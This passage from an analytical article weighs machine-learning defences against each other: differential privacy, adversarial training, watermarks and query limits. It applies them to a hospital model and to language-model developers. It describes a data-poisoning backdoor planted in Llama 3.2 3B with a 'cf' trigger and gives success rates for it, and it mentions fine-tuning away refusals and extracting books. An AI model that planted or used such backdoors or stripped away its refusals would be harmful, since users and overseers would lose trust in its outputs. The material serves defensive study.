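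The second prediction was that explanations would help with property inference. An attacker who saw only the explanations tried to tell whether women made up half of the training data or a tenth of it. The attacker was right 65 to 81 per cent of the time with 15 attributes, depending on the kind of explanation, and 50 to 60 per cent of the time with 35. Explanations evidently leak such facts, but the researchers compared these results only with guessing, not with an attack on the model's ordinary answers, so explanations may not add much to what the answers already leak.

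Both predictions came true, but neither concerns a conflict among the three goals. The framework also lists only one factor for model secrecy, the number of parameters. The researchers claim only a correlation. Torp and colleagues (2026) found that a network that had memorised shuffled names yielded no usable faces, which also challenges the conjecture, at least for image reconstruction.

### Def\Con: a quick check for conflicts

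*Combining Machine Learning Defenses without Conflicts* tackles a narrower problem. Instead of predicting how a defence affects every attack, Duddu and colleagues ask whether two existing defences will still work when an owner uses both. Their procedure, Def\Con, takes the defences in the order in which the owner applies them:

1. Do both act at the same stage, which may be before, during or after training? If so, go to step 2. Otherwise, go to step 3.
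2. Does the second defence change the whole model or all the data? If so, it will probably overwrite the first, and the two conflict. If it changes only some records or answers, or nothing at all, they are compatible.
3. Does the first defence rely on a weakness in the model? If not, they are compatible.
4. Does the second defence remove that weakness? If so, they conflict. If not, they are compatible.

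Def\Con predicts that a backdoor watermark will conflict with DP-SGD. The owner plants the watermark in the data before training, and DP-SGD acts during training. The watermark relies on the model learning a backdoor from a few odd inputs, and DP-SGD makes that less likely. Szyller and Asokan had already found this conflict in their experiments.

An owner can train a model with DP-SGD and then add a watermark at the interface by deliberately giving wrong answers to 0.2 per cent of queries, so that a surrogate will learn them. Def\Con predicts that the two defences are compatible because they act at different stages and DP-SGD doesn't rely on any weakness. In tests, surrogates reproduced 100 per cent of the watermark on Fashion-MNIST and 79 per cent on UTKFace, a set of face photographs, compared with 100 and 78 per cent without DP-SGD.

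The researchers compared Def\Con with a simpler rule, under which two defences are compatible whenever they act at different stages. They used balanced accuracy, which is the average of the percentage of compatible pairs and the percentage of conflicting pairs that are classified correctly. On eight pairs with known results, Def\Con scored 90 per cent and the simpler rule 40 per cent. On 30 new pairs, the simpler rule scored 36 per cent. Def\Con scored 81 per cent at first, and 86 per cent after the researchers adjusted the settings of one pair to remove its conflict.

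These scores make Def\Con look somewhat better than it is. The researchers refined the procedure using earlier work, which is also the source of the eight known pairs. Among the new pairs, all five conflicts that Def\Con correctly predicted combine a backdoor-based watermark with a defence designed to remove backdoors, so an engineer could have guessed them without it.

Def\Con's mistakes on the new pairs were also dangerous, because it labelled conflicting pairs as compatible. In one pair, an owner trains a model adversarially and then prunes it, deleting some parameters to remove backdoors. Robust accuracy fell from 77 to 46 per cent on Fashion-MNIST and from 37 per cent to zero on UTKFace. Def\Con can rule out bad combinations with little effort, but an owner should still test any combination it labels compatible.

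The evidence comes only from classifiers, and almost all of it from small images. The researchers could use only four of their 11 defences on census records, which are more like the hospital's data. They also tested six sets of three defences and found that all three could work together. One set combined adversarial training, explanations and the interface watermark. None of the six sets included DP-SGD, so these tests don't show that a model can meet all three goals at once.

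### What Amulet measured

*AMULET* (Waheed, Duddu and Szyller, 2025) describes a software library for testing how one defence affects several attacks. In its experiments, adversarial training had no consistent effect on attribute inference, in which an attacker guesses a hidden trait such as race. On census records, the attacker's accuracy rose by only about two percentage points.

Adversarial training may make model extraction easier. As the researchers trained against larger alterations, the surrogates' fidelity, or how often they agreed with the original model, rose from 95 to 98 per cent on census records and from 88 to almost 100 per cent on face photographs. But the original face classifier got worse, and the share of agreed answers that were right fell from 84 to 66 per cent. An accurate copy of a poor model is of little use to a competitor. The census comparison also didn't include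 a surrogate of an ordinarily trained model, so it doesn't show what adversarial training adds.

The most useful result concerns DP-SGD and backdoors in a language model. Waheed and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B to judge whether film reviews were positive, using 67,349 training records. They inserted the letters "cf" into some records and gave those records a label of the attacker's choosing. The table shows how often the trigger then produced that label:

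| Poisoned records | No defence | DP-SGD, epsilon 8 | DP-SGD, epsilon 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 17% | 2% | 1% |
| 67 | 99% | 4% | 2% |
| 673 | 100% | 55% | 50% |
| 3,367 | 100% | 97% | 99% |

DP-SGD stopped a backdoor of 67 records and had no effect on one of 3,367. Waheed and colleagues link this to differential privacy's weaker guarantee for larger groups. But that guarantee can't explain why DP-SGD stopped the smaller backdoor, because at an epsilon of 1 the group epsilon for 67 records is 67, which sets no useful limit. Clipping and noise worked better than the guarantee requires. They reduced accuracy by at most 2.0 percentage points at an epsilon of 8 and 7.6 points at an epsilon of 1.

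ONION, a filter that deletes words a language model rates as out of place, cut the backdoor's success to about 8 per cent or less, regardless of how many records the attacker had poisoned. A trigger made of ordinary words would probably be harder to detect than a stray "cf", which is easy to spot.

### The hospital's choices

Suppose the hospital has records of 10,000 patients from a district of 100,000 people, and its model diagnoses diseases from laboratory values. The hospital should set the privacy budget first, because it can't take back a leaked diagnosis. If it treats all of a patient's visits as one record and sets epsilon to 1, an attacker with a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent could correctly name at most 27 patients on average, and would also wrongly name about 90 people who were never patients. With epsilon set to 3, the attacker could correctly name up to 200 patients on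 average.

This choice improves privacy but makes the model less reliable. In tests by Duddu and colleagues, DP-SGD lowered accuracy from 91 to 87 per cent on Fashion-MNIST (epsilon 1.4) and from 80 to 74 per cent on UTKFace (epsilon 2.9). Both datasets consist of images, so these results are only a rough guide to laboratory values. The loss will probably be worst for patients with rare diseases, since work surveyed by Duddu, Szyller and Asokan found that DP-SGD reduces accuracy most on underrepresented classes. The hospital should therefore measure accuracy for each disease and refer patients to a doctor wherever the model does badly.

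The privacy guarantee also covers probabilities and explanations computed from the parameters, so the hospital can let the interface return more. The remaining conflict is between reliability and secrecy. The hospital should favour reliability and return the diagnosis, its probability and the names of the test results that mattered most, so that clinics know which cases to double-check. This weakens secrecy, because probabilities make a simple model easy to copy, though withholding the full gradient slows copying a little.

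Query limits can't recover much of that secrecy, because copying a simple model takes no more queries than ordinary use. Asokan considers current methods of preventing or detecting model extraction ineffective. A limit somewhat above normal use would help reliability more, since attacks like the one on MetaMind need thousands of answers. This limit doesn't weaken any of the three goals, but a clinic could run out of queries during an epidemic.

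Adversarial training for robustness is a harder choice because it can make membership inference easier, as Song and colleagues found, and adding DP-SGD to counter this reduces accuracy. Def\Con would class the two as conflicting because both change the whole model during training, but its developers did not test any of the ten pairs of this kind.

The hospital would gain little from adversarial training against deliberate tampering. Someone who can alter a patient's laboratory values can enter plainly false ones, which would mislead a doctor too, and needn't limit himself to tiny changes. The hospital should instead shift its test records by the laboratory's known measurement error and see how often the diagnosis changes. If it changes often, adversarial training within that range is worthwhile despite its drawbacks. Otherwise the hospital should leave it out, which favours privacy and ordinary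 accuracy over resistance to deliberate small changes.

Auditors should be able to run any computation on the model through a controlled interface. This access helps reliability but weakens secrecy, because gradients can reveal enough to copy a small model. The hospital therefore needs a contract that forbids auditors from copying its model. Differential privacy already protects its patients' data.

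The interface watermark was the best ownership check in Def\Con's tests. But it gives wrong answers to 0.2 per cent of queries, so if the hospital sells 100,000 diagnoses a year, 200 would be deliberate misdiagnoses, which no hospital could justify. A backdoor watermark may not survive model extraction or DP-SGD, and dataset inference might lead the hospital to accuse an innocent competitor. The hospital should rely on query logs and contracts instead of a technical check, although this again means weaker protection for model secrecy.

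With these choices the hospital can meet the privacy goal and, for common diseases, probably the reliability goal. It can't meet the secrecy goal as defined here, because a determined customer could still copy the model. Secrecy seems the right goal to give up, because the hospital can recover some of its losses through the courts, while a patient can't regain her privacy or undo a wrong treatment.

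### Different owners, different priorities

| Choice | Hospital's classifier | Open-weight language model | Commercial language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | Epsilon of 1 per patient | Deduplication, and differential privacy for sensitive data | Deduplication, output filters, and DP-SGD when fine-tuning on private data |
| Output | Diagnosis, probability and main reasons | Beyond the owner's control | Text, with a summary of the reasoning |
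| Query limits | Above normal use | Impossible | Limits, with detection across accounts |
| Robustness | Tests within measurement error | Refusal training, tested against people who have the parameters | Refusal training, filters and limits on tools |
| Auditor access | Any computation, through a controlled interface | Parameters open to all, documents on request | Any computation, through a controlled interface |
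| Ownership check | Logs and contracts | Checksums, to expose altered copies | Account records |

A developer that publishes a model's parameters gives up secrecy and every defence that depends on controlling access. Privacy then has to come from the training itself, and VaultGemma's test scores are the best evidence of how much training for privacy can reduce accuracy.

Publishing a model both helps and hurts its reliability. Outside researchers can examine the model without asking permission, but users can fine-tune away its refusals, and the developer can't recall copies that people have downloaded. The developer should therefore finish its strongest tests, including attacks that use the parameters, before publishing anything.

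The developer of a commercial language model has the opposite priority, since copying threatens its income. It can watch for distillation across accounts, verify customers and hide the model's reasoning. Hiding the reasoning hurts reliability because users can no longer inspect it, and outside auditors with deeper access can make up for only part of that loss. Reliability suffers more if the developer alters the output to make it less useful for copying, as in antidistillation sampling.

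Training-data privacy is usually the weakest of the three for such a model. Differential privacy throughout training would make the model much worse than its competitors, so the developer has to rely on deduplication and filters, which don't guarantee privacy. DP-SGD is better suited to fine-tuning on a customer's private records. The test on Llama 3.2 3B suggests that it could lower performance by as little as two percentage points, but that was for a simple task at an epsilon of 8, which formally guarantees almost no protection.

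### What has been tested at the scale of language models

Commercial developers already combine refusal training, output filters and account checks in one system, so an attack on it tests them together. Ahmed and colleagues carried out such attacks in 2025, when they extracted books from four commercial models. These attacks show what gets past the combined defences, but not which defence helped or whether one weakened another.

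Nobody appears to have published a test that combines differential privacy, training against jailbreaks and a defence against distillation in one language model, even one with only three billion parameters. Google trained VaultGemma, which has about a billion parameters, with differential privacy. Waheed and colleagues tested DP-SGD and ONION separately on a model with about three billion parameters. The leading models of 2026 are far larger than either.

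Results from small classifiers are a poor substitute for tests on language models, because the defences differ. Adversarial training on images assumes that an attacker can change each colour value only by a limited amount, but someone writing a jailbreak faces no such limit. DP-SGD could also weaken refusal training. In Waheed and colleagues' experiment, it kept the model from learning a behaviour taught by 67 of 67,349 records, and a developer may have only a few dozen examples for teaching a model to refuse a rare but dangerous request.
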